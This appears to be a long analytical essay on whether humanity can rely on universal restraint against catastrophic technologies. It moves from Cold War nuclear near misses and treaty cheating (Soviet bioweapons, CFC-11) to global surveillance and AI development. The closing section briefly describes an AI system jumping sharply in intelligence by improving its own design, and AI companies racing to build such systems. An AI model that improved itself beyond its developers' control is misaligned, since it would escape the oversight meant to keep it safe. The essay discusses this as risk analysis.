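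Soviet planners had designed their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, so even if Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors would probably have waited for radar confirmation or explosions. The popular account, in which Petrov saved the world, assumes they would have launched as soon as the satellites reported an attack. They could have launched sooner, though. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, notes that at the arsenal's peak, thousands of Soviet warheads were on alert and ready for use at short notice.

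Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, decided not to raise his own side's alert level in response. Soviet leaders might have seen a matching alert as the last step before an attack.

A secret American review later found that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015). In explaining why nothing worse had happened, the review found that the general had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance", as Jones, Blanton and Harper's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* reports.

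Historians disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, thought the documents suggested both bluster and real fear of a war by miscalculation. Files that the National Security Archive (2018) published later support the view that the fear was real. In a secret speech, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said that the agency's main objective since 1981 had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Senior Soviet officials did fear a Western first strike under cover of the Able Archer exercise, though some feared it more than others. But the historian Simon Miles has argued that the exercise never brought the two sides close to war.

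### Luck or safeguards

These three cases could be seen as lucky escapes or as successes for the people and procedures that prevented a nuclear attack. All three ended well, which is some evidence for the second view. If each had a 50 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it all three times was 12.5 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it was 73 per cent, about six times as high. But three cases are very few. Even with a 60 per cent chance of nuclear use each time, the world would avoid it in all three cases about 6 per cent of the time.

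Other near misses may still be unknown to the public. The submarine commanders tried to keep the B-59 incident secret for almost 40 years. If there had been thirty incidents and each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance of surviving them all would have been only 4 per cent. Learning of another old near miss is therefore a reason to think that attempts at defection were more common, but also that q, the chance of stopping one, was higher. Because there have still been no nuclear attacks since 1945, the discovery should usually change the overall estimate of risk less than one might expect from how frightening the incident was.

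What stopped each incident matters more for judging future risk. An officer trained to compare satellite warnings with radar will probably be there for the next false alarm, but a general with Perroots's instincts may not be, and nobody can rely on luck such as a blocked stairway.

Safeguards also have to fail independently to give much protection. Suppose a false alarm has to pass four people before anyone launches a missile, and each independently catches nine errors in ten. Only one false alarm in 10,000 gets through. If the last three people simply accept the first person's judgment, one in ten gets through. Soviet leaders who expected an American first strike in 1983 might have been too ready to believe a warning from Petrov, so his superiors were probably a weaker safeguard that night than they would have been in a calmer year.

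### Accidents in complex organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however carefully people run them. He called such accidents "normal accidents" in a 1984 book of that name, which followed the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways their designers did not foresee. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anybody can step in. A backup may catch a fault, but it adds another part that can fail or confuse the operators.

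Other researchers were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people did dangerous work with very few accidents, and credited constant training, backups and leaders who put safety first. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the history of American nuclear forces. Those forces had never had an accidental nuclear explosion or launched a missile by mistake, which seemed to support the optimists, but Sagan found far more close calls than he had expected.

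During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence, then set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm ring the takeoff bell for nuclear-armed fighter aircraft. The pilots were already moving when someone drove out to stop them.

Another case involved a backup for the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The United States kept a bomber with nuclear weapons circling nearby so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a cable had merely failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. Its weapons did not produce a nuclear explosion, but if they had destroyed the radar, the accident would have looked like an attack.

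Sagan also doubted that organisations learn enough from close calls, because people hide mistakes that could end their careers. The Soviet submarine commanders did much the same. Their draft report for a briefing in Moscow, which Arkhipov probably wrote, describes the American forces at length but leaves out the incident on B-59. Because nobody had told the Soviet leaders about the danger, they could not have corrected it.

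Perrow's theory, like Yudkowsky's deck of cards, gives reasons to expect an accident eventually, but no rate. Sagan's evidence is about close calls that ended well, so an optimist can reply that some safeguard worked every time. His strongest point is that an organisation won't become safer with experience, as optimists expect, if its members hide that experience.

### Histories with nobody left to count

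Near misses raise another difficulty, because if one of them had led to a war that killed everybody, nobody would now be looking at the record. Every civilization that examines its own history will find that it has never been destroyed, however dangerous its past was.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) examines this problem for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists estimate how often such disasters happen from traces of past ones. But a recent disaster that prevented observers from existing would have left no one to study its traces, so the paper concludes that this method systematically underestimates how often the most destructive kinds occur.

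Suppose a disaster strikes half of all planets during some period, and intelligent life survives it one time in ten. Out of 100 planets, 50 escape the disaster, and 5 of the 50 it strikes still have observers afterwards. Only 5 of the 55 planets with observers have therefore had the disaster. Observers who estimated its frequency by counting past disasters would get about 9 per cent instead of 50.

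In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas agrees that we could never find an "omnicidal" catastrophe, one that permanently wiped out life, in our own past, but rejects the idea that this biases estimates of risk. Our existence is also evidence, because we were more likely to survive if the danger was low. Humanity has a 92 per cent chance of lasting 81 years if the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent, but only a 19 per cent chance if it is 2 per cent. Someone who considers both our existence and the absence of such a catastrophe from our past should therefore treat the lower figure as almost five times better supported than the higher one, as they would for any other danger.

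A defender of the shadow could answer that we were bound to find ourselves alive whatever the risk, so our survival cannot favour either figure. The usual reply is that a prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have noticed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. This reply seems persuasive when one particular group of people was at risk all along. It is harder to apply to disasters before humans existed, because it is less clear who would have been there to notice that the Earth had escaped.

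Survivorship could seriously distort an estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction, but it has little effect on an estimate of the risk of nuclear use. Ćirković and colleagues are concerned with catastrophes that leave no observers. If a state had destroyed one city in 1962 or 1983, billions of people would have survived to record it, and even a war that killed a third of humanity would leave many people to do so. Suppose that one nuclear attack in ten would have led to extinction, and that the shadow argument is right. Only nine-tenths of attacks would then leave anyone to record them, and the limit from 81 years without an attack would rise from 3.6 per cent to about 4.

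### What forecasters expect

Because the record leaves so much open, researchers have also asked people to estimate the risk. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They asked for the probability that by 2045 "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" would kill more than 10 million people within five years. The median was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public gave 10 per cent.

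In an earlier tournament, in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants about the chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least a tenth. *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war* (tetraspace, 2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, has a much lower threshold.

| Event | Who answered | Estimate | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|
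| More than 10 million deaths within five years, by 2045 | 110 experts, 2024 | 5 per cent | 0.25 per cent |
| The same | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 1 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| World population down by at least a tenth, by 2100 | 12 experts, 2022 | 8 per cent | 0.11 per cent |
| The same | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 4 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| Any nuclear detonation as an act of war, by 2050 | 501 Metaculus users, late 2025 | 25 per cent | 1.2 per cent |

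The Metaculus figure is close to Laplace's rule, which gives about 23 per cent for the same period. We should expect the other figures to be lower, because most nuclear attacks might kill far fewer than 10 million people. But dividing 5 per cent by 25 per cent would poorly estimate how often a first use would become a catastrophe, because the two figures come from different people answering different questions.

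Small changes in how a question is asked can also change the answer. Metaculus' *How many nuclear weapons will be detonated offensively by 2050* (2021) asks users to spread their probabilities over possible numbers of weapons. They put 45.8 per cent on fewer than one, which implies a 54 per cent chance of at least one, about twice the figure in the table. They also put 5.5 per cent on more than 50,000, several times the number that now exist, so some users had presumably not thought carefully about the ends of the scale.

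The experts in 2024 thought the danger depended heavily on particular events. The median participant expected a violent conflict between Russia and NATO to triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to roughly double it. The median expert put the chance of a Russia-NATO conflict by 2030 at 5 per cent and thought an invasion of Taiwan five times as likely. An accidental nuclear explosion would not have changed the median participant's forecast. Sagan would probably have found that surprising, since such an explosion would be strong evidence that the safeguards were worse than people had believed.

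A later version of this study, the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, reports the same medians without a new survey. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey of 447 geopolitical analysts and professional futurists, conducted in November and December 2025. Of these, 78 per cent predicted that nobody would use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years, compared with 52 per cent in the previous year's survey. The other 22 per cent is a share of respondents, not the probability of nuclear use. If all 447 had put that probability at 40 per cent, all of them could still have predicted no use.

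That survey also came before New START expired and the United States and Israel began their second bombing campaign against Iran. A rise of 26 percentage points in one year suggests that such answers change with the news, and this rise may reflect declining fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Yet 85 per cent of respondents expected at least one more country or territory to acquire nuclear weapons by 2036.

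Nobody has shown that people can forecast rare events decades ahead. Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. Older estimates are also hard to grade. In a 2005 survey, 79 security experts gave a median estimate of 20 per cent for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but if the estimate was exactly right, there was an 80 per cent chance of no attack.

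The disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters in 2024 is also hard to settle with evidence. The experts' estimate implies a 95 per cent chance of reaching 2045 without a catastrophe on that scale, and the superforecasters' implies a 99 per cent chance. Reaching 2045 without one would therefore give almost no evidence about which group was right, even though the experts think the danger is five times as great as the superforecasters do.

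## Ways to depend less on universal restraint

Nobody can say with much confidence how likely each nuclear-armed state is to use its weapons. But the risk of a global catastrophe also depends on how many states have them, how often somebody stops an attempt to use them, and whether the world can survive an attempt that succeeds. Governments can work on these three factors without knowing p, each actor's yearly chance of defecting.

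If q is the chance that somebody stops an attempt, and c the chance that a breach becomes a global catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes over the whole period is about

N · p · T · (1 − q) · c

and when this number is small, it is also roughly the chance of at least one. The table starts from the base case of nine actors, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of defecting in a year, over a century.

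| Situation | Expected catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops any attempt, and every breach is a catastrophe | 0.9 | 59 per cent |
| The same, with three actors instead of nine | 0.3 | 26 per cent |
| Nine actors, but somebody stops nine attempts in ten | 0.09 | 8.6 per cent |
| The same, and the world can survive nine breaches in ten | 0.009 | 0.9 per cent |

Several moderate improvements can therefore lower the risk as much as near-perfect restraint would. Without any of them, reducing the risk to 0.9 per cent would require each actor's yearly chance of defecting to fall to about one in 100,000.

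The risk is proportional to the share of attempts that get through. Raising q, the share stopped, from 98 to 99 per cent therefore halves the risk, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent cuts the risk by only a fiftieth.

The factors also affect one another. A country that builds a missile shield may become more willing to attack, or its rival may fear that it will. Catching defectors, however, can reassure everyone. In the assurance game with ten actors and payoffs of 10, 0 and 8, an actor had to be 97.6 per cent sure that each of the others would hold back before it made sense to do the same. If somebody stops nine attempts in ten, and a failed attempt does no harm, being about 76 per cent sure of each is enough.

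### Fewer capable actors

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly partly because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the American bomb designer Ted Taylor, who thought anyone who had the material would find building a bomb alarmingly simple. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep track of their nuclear material. Bostrom would also discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for easier access to bombs.

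The number of nuclear-armed states can also fall. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and by 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. Going from nine states to three would be far harder, because six governments would have to give up weapons that they think protect them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, after Ukraine had given up its warheads, has made it harder to persuade them. The total risk would also hardly change if the six states that disarmed were the most cautious ones.

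Controlling materials works only if a weapon needs something scarce. In Bostrom's imagined history, where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials, governments confiscate batteries and ban glass, and people hide what they need. He also doubts that secrecy could last. If the United States closed its physics departments without explanation, the students would wonder why, and some would work it out.

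Biology is somewhere between these extremes. Pathogens can multiply, and published knowledge is hard to take back, but some of the equipment is still specialised. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines. Most research could continue, but fewer people would be able to do harm, at least until the machines became cheap enough to build at home.

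### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. It has never had a formal system for checking that its members comply. The Soviet Union signed it while beginning a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

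In *Biopreparat* (2022), Chas Bartolome dates the modern Soviet programme to 1971. The programme continued while the treaty was negotiated, signed and brought into force. An organisation called Biopreparat ran a secret network of research, testing and production sites. Counting its earlier phases, the Soviet programme lasted about 65 years, compared with 27 for the American one, and was many times larger than any other country's.

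Smallpox was one of the diseases the Soviet military prepared as weapons, and it continued this work after the World Health Organization declared in 1980 that the disease no longer occurred naturally. Eradication led governments to end vaccination, which left their populations more vulnerable to a state that was secretly breaking the weapons treaty. In the formula, ending vaccination raised c.

In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory, which gave other governments reason to be suspicious. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States had no right to send inspectors. The treaty allows a member to complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, the only member to have used this procedure is Russia, which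 pursued a debunked accusation about laboratories in Ukraine in 2022.

Two insiders eventually revealed the scale of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected in October 1989, and Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland's CISSM (2019). The Federation of American Scientists reports that Pasechnik revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

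President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed and ordered its closure. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quoted in *Soviet biological weapons program*, conclude that his order was "not obeyed". Twelve years later, Hart (2004) complained in *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* that Russia had still released little authoritative information about the programme.

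Even fairly weak inspections might have exposed the programme. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year, it would have had only about one chance in six of staying secret for the seventeen years between the treaty's signing and Pasechnik's defection. But a programme that needed only one year would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping discovery.

Real inspectors might also have done worse than 10 per cent. The same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons, and a government can steer visitors away from secret buildings. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq visited only sites the government had declared and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. States later agreed on stronger inspection rules, but each country can choose whether to accept them.

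### A gas that anyone could measure

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, also relied on governments to report honestly. It banned the production of chemicals called CFCs worldwide from 2010. By then members were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Old foam and refrigeration equipment still leaked the gas, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster as production ended.

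By 2013 the concentration of the gas was falling more slowly. In 2018 scientists at NOAA (the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency) and elsewhere reported that emissions had risen, probably because somebody was making the gas again. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021) puts global emissions at about 56,000 tonnes a year from 2008 to 2012 and about 70,000 tonnes a year during the suspected violation.

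Two independent networks had been measuring CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. In Hawaii, its levels rose and fell with those of other industrial pollutants, and the winds showed that emissions from eastern Asia could affect the air there. Researchers then used wind records and readings from two stations in eastern Asia to trace plumes of polluted air back to their sources. At least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 followed a similar pattern, which suggested that factories were producing new gas. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers' account in Dialogue Earth, concludes that the results strongly suggest a violation of the treaty.

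China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about a quarter in a single year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019. The fall came before the pandemic, so lockdowns can't explain it. About 60 per cent of it came from eastern China, give or take 30 percentage points.

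Stephen Montzka, who led that study, called the episode "a major test for the Montreal Protocol, which it appears to have passed" (Cosmos' *Down with global CFCs*). That seems fair, but the cheating was never fully explained. China's inspectors found far less production than the air measurements implied, and nobody has identified the sources outside eastern China, because the monitoring networks have gaps. Cheating may still have added up to 24,000 tonnes to emissions in 2019. The illegal production also left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of gas in foam and other products, which will leak for years. Montzka and colleagues still expect the damage to the ozone layer to be limited if production has stopped.

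### Why only one violation was easy to find

Scientists could discover the CFC-11 cheating without China's permission because the gas mixes into air that they can sample in Hawaii. A secret weapons laboratory might release nothing that outsiders can detect unless there is an accident, as at Sverdlovsk. Exposing the Soviet programme therefore depended on defectors who were willing to talk.

The violators also differed. The Soviet government was breaking a treaty it should have enforced. Nobody has shown that China's government organised the production of CFC-11, and it had the power to police the factories. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) suggests that quick reporting, followed by action from Chinese industry and government, may have prevented a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

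Even a cooperative government needs to know there is a problem, and China began its inspections only after scientists had published the strange measurements. *Major Climate Win* (2021), by the EIA, a campaign group that had investigated China's foam industry, also credits a worldwide response to evidence from the air and the ground. A treaty's members can improve their chances of finding out by measuring things that cheaters can't easily hide. After the CFC-11 affair, the members of the Montreal Protocol began working on better ways to locate future emissions, according to idw, a German science news service.

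But the response to CFC-11 was also slow. About five years passed between the first excess emissions and the announcement, and another year before emissions fell. That was fast enough for a gas that damages the ozone layer gradually, but it would have been far too slow for a pathogen that could spread around the world in weeks. If the harm is that fast, somebody has to detect the preparations, or other people have to be able to survive the attack.

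### Making a breach survivable

How destructive a technology is depends partly on the world around it. Nielsen points out that fire is far less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building rules, and that whether a microbe causes a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems can fight it. These defences work even if nobody knows who the attacker is or why they attacked.

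Bostrom recommends faster detection of outbreaks, stronger public health services and better air filters. These also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so unlike measures that only stop deliberate attacks, they are worth having even if nobody ever tries to start a pandemic on purpose.

Nielsen notes that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. A company that develops a better air filter can charge its customers, but it can't charge the other people who avoid infection because those customers stayed healthy. One standard remedy is to tax technologies that endanger other people, as a carbon tax does for pollution. However, it is hard to set a tax on a danger nobody has seen yet.

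Some dangers may have no good defence. Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear weapons, and a partial defence could make nuclear war more likely. A shield that could stop a few dozen missiles but not a thousand would be little use against a full attack, but it might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being struck first. The enemy would then have more reason to fear a first strike. Other ways to lower c, such as reliable communication between governments after a first use, don't have this drawback.

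### Holding out until a defence exists

If people can eventually defend themselves against a technology, restraint only has to last until then. In the base case, the chance of a defection within ten years is less than 9 per cent. Bostrom therefore recommends differential technological development, his term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Protection should ideally arrive before the dangerous technology or, if it can't, soon after.

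Suppose nine actors would gain a dangerous capability in 20 years and a defence would arrive 30 years after that. The chance that at least one of them would defect before the defence arrived would be about 24 per cent. Delaying the capability by ten years and bringing the defence forward by ten would shorten the gap to ten years and reduce the chance to 8.6 per cent. Shortening a gap like this could be more realistic than making a permanent ban work, since a ban might need to survive changes of government, wars and new inventions for centuries.

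Some enthusiasts for rapid progress want to speed up all technology. If everything in this example happened twice as fast, the gap would last 15 years instead of 30, and the chance of a defection would fall to 12.6 per cent. That holds only if a defence comes and p stays the same even though governments have half as long to prepare. If people also invented new dangers twice as often, much of the benefit would disappear.

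To favour protective technologies, people need to know which ones they are. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that governments can recognise dangerous branches in advance. He compares the map to a car mechanic's mental picture of an engine, which is detailed enough to find a fault without describing every part.

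Mapping dangerous inventions could help with technologies that are close to existing ones. It would be harder for more distant technologies, because the people making the map would lack the kind of experience a mechanic gains from seeing many engines fail. A detailed map could also be very useful to someone who wanted to build one of the inventions. Nielsen worries that just naming such a possibility can encourage people to pursue it, and he admits that the puzzle of finding one appeals to him as a scientist. Whoever made the map would have to keep parts of it secret, which would again depend on the restraint of everyone who had seen those parts.

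### What Ostrom learned from lasting commons

People have managed to share some resources without relying on everyone to behave perfectly. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990), including Swiss mountain pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals. People had managed some of them successfully for hundreds of years. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin a shared resource unless the government took control of it or divided it into private property.

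Ostrom found that the lasting systems had several things in common. It was clear who could use the resource, and the rules suited local conditions. Most of the people who had to follow the rules could help change them. The users monitored one another, or employed monitors who answered to them. Penalties for breaking a rule were usually small at first and larger for repeated or serious offences. The users also had quick, cheap ways to settle disputes, and the government did not prevent them from organising themselves. Larger systems, such as networks of canals, often consisted of smaller groups inside bigger ones.

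Regular monitoring caught cheats and gave people grounds to believe that most others were keeping to the rules. Ostrom thought that people who believed this would keep to the rules too. In a Spanish canal system, monitoring took little extra effort because a farmer waiting for his turn already had good reason to watch the farmer before him.

None of these systems needed everybody to obey all the time. Ostrom retells a case from Japan in which village guards caught a large group, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles in the common forest before the permitted date. The group needed the poles for their vegetables, and the village had set the date too late that year. The village asked them for a donation to the local school instead of the usual fine. Insisting on the fine might have damaged the system more than the offence did.

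That kind of mercy is possible because a few people cutting wood too early won't destroy a forest, which can grow back. Ostrom's findings are therefore most useful for dangers that build up gradually, such as CFC-11 emissions. For sudden dangers, they could still help with the steps that come before the harm. A state that is late with a report on its nuclear material can receive a question, then an extra inspection, then a penalty, and the other states don't have to treat the first lapse as the end of the agreement.

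Her cases were also much easier than nuclear disarmament. Neighbours met often, depended on the same resource, and could see what the others were doing. A government that hides a weapons programme from its rivals may have no comparable relationship or shared resource to lose if they find out.

### Policing everyone

Bostrom thinks the measures above are worth taking but can't deal with every danger. If one person could kill billions using common materials, controls on ingredients would not help, and the threat of punishment would not deter the "apocalyptic residual". The police would have to stop every attempt in advance.

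Nick Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. AI systems check the recordings for suspicious activity and alert an official, who can question the wearer or send the police. At around $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output, and it might save money by preventing ordinary crime.

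Surveillance inside countries would not stop states from attacking one another. To prevent such attacks, Bostrom proposes global governance strong enough to forbid all states from using the dangerous technology and to inspect them as closely as necessary. A global body might also keep its own nuclear weapons in case a state broke the agreement. And if a single malicious act could kill billions, every state would have to police its citizens, because a state that refused on privacy grounds would put all the others at risk.

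Bostrom argues for building these powers early because a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests building one in advance without using it fully. Treaties are slow too. The superpowers spent decades in fear of nuclear war and still managed only limited disarmament, although getting rid of most of their weapons could have saved them more than ten trillion dollars.

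He treats the danger as one reason to do this and leaves open whether the reasons against it are stronger. For now, he thinks it may be wise to begin with smaller steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories, better protection for whistleblowers and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention.

### Abuse, resentment and mistakes

Bostrom accepts the objection that a government with these powers could use them against its critics. Surveillance could protect a dictator from rebellion or let an intolerant majority hunt down people who live differently. A world government that became oppressive might last indefinitely, because no other country would be left to oppose it or show people a better alternative.

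Bostrom replies that careful design could reduce the danger. The system could require the consent of several independent bodies to operate, and it could blur faces and hide names unless an investigation needed them. He adds that a system designed calmly might keep frightened governments from building a worse one after an attack. This argument works only if the careful system would satisfy those governments. After the loss of a city, they might remove its safeguards.

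Nielsen shares the fear of a police state but asks whether surveillance could protect liberty as well as safety. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about an average citizen, yet has done surprisingly little harm. He also thinks surveillance systems could be much improved, since most have had little outside oversight. But the comparison with Apple is less reassuring than it looks, because Apple has competitors, has to obey courts, and can't arrest anybody. A global police force might have none of these limits, so it could behave more like the Stasi.

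Surveillance might also create some of the enemies it is supposed to catch. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule drives some people to hate humanity itself. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance stopped nine attempts in ten but made ten times as many people try, the number of successful attacks would stay the same. The novel isn't evidence of how large the effect is, and Ćirković calls for more research on it. He mainly wants to add to Bostrom's proposals, with more effort put into preventing tyranny and deradicalizing people.

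Honest officials would make mistakes as well. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Suppose there are 8,000 plotters worldwide, or one person in a million. A system that wrongly accused one innocent person in 10,000 would accuse about 800,000, or roughly a hundred for each plotter. If it also caught 99 per cent of the plotters, it would still miss 80. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching them all, its chance of missing any given plotter could be no more than about one in 800,000. So if one successful plot is enough for disaster, policing has to be almost as reliable as universal restraint would otherwise need to be.

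A central authority could also misjudge a technology. If it banned a line of research that would have led to a vaccine, no other country could continue the work and show that the ban was a mistake. Its rules might also make a law-abiding company give up a useful process while failing to stop a secret weapons programme. Scientists outside China noticed the CFC-11 emissions because they did not depend on China's own reports. A world authority would need similarly independent critics, and would have to tolerate them when they embarrassed it.

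These risks have to be weighed against the danger that the measures are meant to reduce. If a world authority cut the combined yearly risk from nine actors from 0.9 to 0.09 per cent, but had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance of one disaster or the other within a century would fall from about 59 to 45 per cent. If the chance of tyranny were above roughly 0.8 per cent a year, the authority would make things worse, assuming that a permanent tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody knows any of these numbers, and people will disagree about how to compare the two outcomes.

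### Doubts about the urn

Some critics question whether the world is as vulnerable as Bostrom fears. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom says humanity has avoided a black one so far only through luck.

Ćirković finds Bostrom's urn model too crude for policy. He argues that luck is hard to prove and that engineers don't pick inventions at random, since each one builds on earlier work. He would rather steer research away from dangerous technologies than wait for them to appear and then police everyone. Bostrom partly anticipates this criticism by suggesting that the balls might have different textures, which would give some clue to their colour, and that pulling out one might drag others with it.

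The colour of a ball may also change. Something that would destroy a civilization without vaccines might only harm one that had them. If people can find a remedy for every danger in time, the urn might contain no truly black balls, and drawing quickly could even be safer than drawing slowly. But the urn model gives no reason to believe that every danger has a remedy, or that people will find it soon enough.

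Nielsen calls the optimistic alternative the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such a technology is extremely unlikely to appear, even with governments as weak as they are now. He believed something like this for most of his life and now doubts it. To show how a danger could go unnoticed, he imagines a planet with no oxygen in its air and grains of magnesium all over its surface. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, and the idea that one could consume their world would sound absurd until they understood enough chemistry to start one. He says he has not done the detailed calculations. The example shows that a world can be vulnerable despite a long, safe history, but not that the Earth is vulnerable.

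Experiments cannot settle the matter, because the hypothesis is about every technology that people might ever invent. Bostrom replies that the case for stronger powers depends on how probable the hypothesis is, so a doubter should give that case less weight but not ignore it. This is reasonable for modest precautions with other benefits, such as detecting outbreaks sooner. It is a weak basis for a system that would watch everyone on Earth, because such a system would certainly do harm and the danger might not exist.

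### Who restrains the enforcer

An enforcer replaces some people's restraint with other people's. Police officers with access to everyone's recordings must not sell them or use them for blackmail, and the commanders of a global nuclear force must not launch its weapons. Governments must also keep funding and obeying the enforcer, and they can stop. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

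The enforcer can still be safer than universal restraint, because its designers can choose how many people have to fail before disaster follows. Suppose nine states jointly control a dangerous weapon, at least five must agree to use it, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of wanting to misuse it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that five or more want to misuse it in the same year is about one in eight trillion. If each state had its own weapon, the chance that at least one would misuse it that year would be 0.9 per cent. In Yudkowsky's terms, joint control would turn a unanimous strategy into a majoritarian one.

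Requiring even more states to agree would make misuse rarer, but it could prevent the enforcer from acting when it should. If each of the nine states has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a necessary action against a cheating state, a majority will support it 99.9 per cent of the time, but all nine will do so only 39 per cent of the time.

The figure of one in eight trillion is far too low, because governments don't fail independently. An extremist movement could take power in several countries, or a shared fear could persuade them all. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year that five of the nine came under the control of people willing to misuse the weapon, the chance of it happening within a century would be about 10 per cent. Joint control would also require all nine nuclear-armed states to hand over their weapons, and any one of them could refuse. Bostrom notes that his hypothesis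 is compatible with a single dominant superpower imposing an arrangement on everyone else. That would remove the need for unanimous consent, but the rest of the world would then depend on the restraint of one state that nobody could overrule.

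## Restraint in developing dangerous AI

An AI company can avoid causing a catastrophe by not building a dangerous system, or by building one and making it safe. If a single system could cause a global catastrophe and nobody could stop it, every developer able to build one would have to do one of these. Suppose five companies go ahead and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of making its system safe. The chance that all five succeed is 59 per cent, and they run a similar risk with each more powerful generation of systems. If four of them hold back, the chance rises to 90 per cent. But each of the five can believe that it is the most careful, and conclude that the world is safest if it builds and the others wait.

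### Whether one system could do so much

Yudkowsky thought that halting a technology tends to require unanimity. In his 2008 chapter, he also considered it likely that an AI system would make a sharp jump in intelligence, perhaps by improving its own design. The future would then depend mainly on which system did so first. If that system were safe, it could help people deal with later ones, so somebody would only have to succeed once. At the time, he preferred trying to make the first system safe to trying to stop everybody. However, this argument gives any developer who trusts its own methods a reason to hurry.

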